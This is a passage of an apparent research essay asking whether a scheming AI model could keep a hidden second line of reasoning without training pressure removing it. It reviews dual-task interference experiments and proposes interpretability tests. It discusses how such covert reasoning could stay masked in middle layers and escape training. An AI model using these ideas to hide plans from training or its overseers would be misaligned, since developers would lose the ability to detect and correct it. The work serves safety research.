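These replies work best for the least dangerous kind of scheming. A model that checks for opportunities rarely or carelessly will miss some or walk into traps. Carlsmith compares its position to that of someone planning a coup in a surveillance state whose police keep trying to trick people into attempting one. Active sabotage should be more demanding still. A spy in the Manhattan Project who only pretended to be loyal could act just like a loyal employee, but a saboteur would have to act differently to do any damage.

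### Whether the features would add harmful noise

Many of the features that a second line of reasoning needs may already be active for the task. A model that answers a request has to represent what the user wants and probably how people will judge the answer, and a scheming model could use the same features. Carlsmith makes a similar point about goals, arguing that any model that understands the world well needs concepts such as honesty and reward. Only the additional features would add noise. If the task has 50 active features in a stream of width 4,096 and the second line of reasoning adds five of equal strength, noise increases by about 5% under the simplest formula.

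A second line of reasoning can't share everything with the first, since a plan that differs from the task has to be represented somewhere in the model's state. The model then has to keep that plan from affecting the output. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models can do this in simple cases. In one experiment, models were told to think about an unrelated word while writing a sentence. The word's representation was active as they wrote, and more strongly than when they were told not to think about it. In some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, the representation had fallen to its normal level by the final layer.

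The paper considers whether the model actively suppresses the word or whether the representation of the next token masks it. In either case, an unrelated thought can be present in the middle of the network and largely absent at the end. The result doesn't rule out that the word interferes with processing the sentence in the middle layers, but a small disturbance there needn't raise the loss, because nonlinear functions can remove it.

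### Whether training would remove the reasoning

Carlsmith also doubts that training is sensitive enough to act on a difference of 0.1%. Other influences could easily outweigh it, such as how much space a model has for written reasoning or when the developers stop training.

Even if training is sensitive enough, it can reduce the interference without removing the reasoning. It could move the extra features to directions that interfere less or make them active less often, and either might take smaller changes to the weights than removing the reasoning altogether. The toy transformer that kept the values of obsolete coins also shows that training doesn't reliably remove information that has become useless.

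A model that reasons about how training will score its answers may get better scores, which would partly make up for the room this reasoning takes. But a model that seeks high scores for their own sake would get the same benefit without having to look for chances to escape.

Developers could try to make the extra reasoning harder. Carlsmith mentions time pressure, limits on computation and traps that take more thought to detect. A narrower residual stream would similarly leave less room for the extra reasoning, but it would also hurt the main task. Carlsmith raises this problem for several such measures, which come close to using less capable models.

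### Counting while following a chain

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count identical items, such as a row of a's separated by commas. They increased the number of items to find where each model could no longer give the exact answer most of the time. Across 205 models, the median limit was 50 items.

They then gave Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash a second task before the sequence. In one version, the model had to follow a pointer chain (a shuffled list of links from one word to another) and report the number attached to the last word. In others, it had to apply a rule to a row or grid of digits and report how many of a certain digit the result would contain. They set the row and grid tasks at 60% of what each model could manage when given that task alone.

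Two control conditions added text but gave the model little extra work. One was a grid of matched length with its answer printed in the prompt, and the other was an encyclopaedia-style passage with a multiple-choice question. The team measured each limit five times and averaged the results.

| Second task | Claude Sonnet 5, items | Share of solo limit | Gemini 3.7 Flash, items | Share of solo limit |
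|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 1.00 | 357 | 1.00 |
| Grid with printed answer | 88 | 0.93 | 324 | 0.91 |
| Reading question | 85 | 0.90 | 367 | 1.03 |
| Pointer chain | 63 | 0.67 | 332 | 0.93 |
| Rule applied to a row | 87 | 0.92 | 387 | 1.08 |
| Rule applied to a grid | 84 | 0.89 | 291 | 0.81 |

The pointer chain clearly hurt Claude Sonnet 5's counting, although the model followed the chain correctly every time. Its limit was between 62 and 64 in all five measurements. The drop for Gemini under the grid rule is less certain, because its measurements vary widely and don't differ reliably from those for the grid with the printed answer. The row rule seemed to lower the limits by 36% and 28% when the team measured each once, but this effect disappeared in repeated measurements.

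Doing two tasks at once can also lower accuracy on the second task. Claude Sonnet 5 counted about as well with the grid rule as with the controls, but it got only 65% of the grid answers right. It also wrote a median of about 800 tokens of reasoning with the grid rule, so it wasn't doing all the computation in a few vectors.

The experiment has no control in which the model sees the chain but isn't asked to follow it. The drop could therefore come from the chain's text, for example because a long list of similar links makes the later sequence harder to process. The existing controls, which add text but no extra work, cut the counting limit in two of three smaller open models, to 78% of the solo value in one and about half in the other.

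The design doesn't force the two tasks to share a vector either, because the chain comes before the items and the model writes the chain's answer before the count. Dai and Fan conclude only that the results are consistent with a shared resource, and that other kinds of interference could explain them.

### Reasoning problems with an added task

*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on three types of problem: solving maths word problems, tracing an item through a chain of statements, and inferring a hidden rule from examples and applying it to a new pair of words. Some prompts added a second task to the same problem, such as remembering a sequence of three words, counting a keyword or doing some arithmetic. The table gives the average accuracy on the main problem.

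| Main problem | No second task | Remembering words | Counting | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Chain of statements | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Hidden rule | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

On the first two types of problem, remembering words hurt performance less than counting or arithmetic did. This suggests that processing is more disruptive than storage, but three words are a small load and remain available in the prompt. Changes that added no second task hurt performance far more. When Gupta and colleagues mixed the steps of the maths problem with those of other problems in the prompt, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%.

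They also trained a small network to score load from 30 summary measurements of a model's activations, such as their size and how much they change between layers. The network learned to tell easier presentations of a problem from harder ones. If every kind of load filled up the same space, a network trained on some kinds should detect the others. It did so for larger numbers of irrelevant problems, but it was close to chance on second tasks unless its training included some. Second tasks mainly changed how closely the representation of the context matched that of the question. This is only weak evidence against a single shared space, because 30 summary measurements could easily miss the interference that matters.

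### Forgotten formatting rules

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) tested whether models follow a formatting rule less often when the prompt also contains other tasks. The prompts asked for a piece of writing that followed a rule, such as using only capital letters, and Mittal added questions from standard benchmarks. OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B followed the rule in 86% to 89% of cases without an added question, but in 67% to 72% with five added maths problems.

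Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the answer. With one added maths problem, DeepSeek's success at ending with a required phrase fell by 50 percentage points, while its compliance with rules against using certain words hardly fell. Each kind of rule had only six prompts, so the individual figures are rough. A ban on a word applies at every token, whereas the model can write a closing phrase only after it has written everything else.

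A more prominent instruction and a reminder at the end raised compliance to between 90% and 100%. The prompts with reminders also left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do, which may be why they often did better than with no added question at all. Because the reminder made the prompt slightly longer, its success is some evidence that the models had enough room for the rule and overlooked it, but the missing task weakens that evidence.

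The formatting rules also made the models less accurate on some benchmark questions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 11 points on a single maths problem and by 6 to 10 points on general multiple-choice questions, but hardly changed on simple factual questions. Mittal highlights a much larger drop for o4-mini, from 93% on one problem without a rule to 27% on three problems with a rule. Because the number of problems also changed, that comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect. However, o4-mini's accuracy was 54% on five problems with a rule, so the number of problems can't fully explain the drop.

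### Sums inserted into sentences

Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, separated the effect of extra text from the effect of extra work. They interleaved sums with the words of a sentence, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =", and asked a yes-or-no question about the sentence. In one condition the model had to solve the sums first, and in another it had to ignore them. A third condition used the sentence without sums.

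Some sentences described implausible events, such as a cocktail blending a bartender. People under mental strain tend to misread these as the more plausible event. Similarly, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini were less accurate on implausible sentences when they solved the sums than when they ignored the sums. The difference was tiny for o3-mini and o4-mini, which both stayed close to 100%.

GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 generally did worse when the text included sums, but they did no worse when solving the sums than when ignoring them. The drop in performance therefore came from the clutter in the text. If the only comparison had been with the plain sentence, the drop would have been wrongly attributed to the second task.

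The team ran the same test on people, and 14 participants remained after screening. Their accuracy on implausible sentences was 92% with plain text, 84% when they ignored the sums and 75% when they solved them. The gap between plausible and implausible sentences also widened, from 2.5 to 6.4 points, but the sample was too small for a statistical test.

### Causes other than width

A second task can lower performance in several ways that have nothing to do with how many dimensions the stream has:

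- **Attention.** Attention to the second task's text can leave less for the first. This would explain why text that a model should ignore can cost as much as text it has to use.
- **Depth.** Each step that depends on an earlier one needs a later layer or another token. Two tasks may need the same heads or neurons at the same stage, even if the stream has room for both sets of results.
- **Instruction-following.** A model may be able to do both tasks and still neglect one because the prompt makes the other more prominent.
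- **Output length.** Writing the answer to one task puts more text between the instruction and the point where the model has to act on it, which fits the many failures at the end of Mittal's answers.

Two tasks that both need deliberate reasoning could also compete for space in a smaller component of the stream, even if the rest of the stream has room. Anthropic calls this component a global workspace, and it holds only a few dozen concepts at a time.

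Dai and Fan found evidence in six open models that at least some counting failures have a cause other than storage. Past the counting limit, a linear readout from an early layer still rose with the true number of items, though more slowly than below the limit. At the last layer, the readout fell as the true number rose. The stream therefore still held some information about the count, but the later layers no longer turned it into the right answer.

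These tests may also overstate how much a second process would reduce performance on the main task if the model had practised it. The tested models had to combine two tasks on instruction, whereas a scheming model would have had its whole training to make its two lines of reasoning compatible. Networks trained to process several inputs at once show that practice can help a lot on some tasks. Even without such training, the effect varies between models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that one model could partly meet a second numerical condition with no loss on its main task, while another lost accuracy.

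Gupta and colleagues found no drop in performance, but their averages have standard errors of about 1 to 2 percentage points, so they could have missed a much smaller drop. Such a drop could still matter in training, which adds up tiny differences in loss over trillions of tokens.

### A measurement that could separate the causes

One could start with an open model and prompts that each contain a question about a passage and a pointer chain. Half the prompts would ask for both answers. The other half would contain the same text but tell the model to ignore the chain, in an instruction of equal length. The model would always give the passage answer first, and one would measure the probability it gives to the correct passage answer. The text and the measured output would then be the same length in both conditions.

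The experimenter would first have to check that the residual stream carries information for both tasks at once. If a linear readout can't recover the chain's intermediate results from the stream where the model forms the passage answer, the model is probably doing the tasks one after the other, and the prompt can't test whether they compete for room.

If the two tasks do meet at the same positions and the passage answer gets worse, two interventions could help find the cause. The first would delete the directions that carry the chain's results at those positions, holding all attention weights fixed. Deleting the same number of random directions would be the control. If only the first deletion restored the passage answer, the chain's features had been interfering with it. The second intervention would leave the features in place and copy in the attention weights from the prompt in which the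 model ignores the chain. If that restored the answer, the cause was attention. If neither intervention worked, the more likely cause would be a shortage of layers, or of heads and neurons that both tasks need.

Interference alone wouldn't show that a wider stream would help, but one could test this by training small versions of Mak and Flanigan's matrix models with streams of different sizes. The models would learn to predict text and, at the same tokens, track several hidden quantities that they rarely have to report. If width is the limit, the loss that tracking adds to text prediction should roughly halve each time the width doubles. If depth is the limit, extra layers should help more than extra width.

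The same models could test the claim that training removes a second process that takes up room. After learning both tasks, they would be trained further on text prediction alone. If competition for room causes the removal, the narrow models should stop tracking the hidden quantities sooner than the wide ones. Ordinary forgetting would be the better explanation if the tracking faded equally fast at every width.
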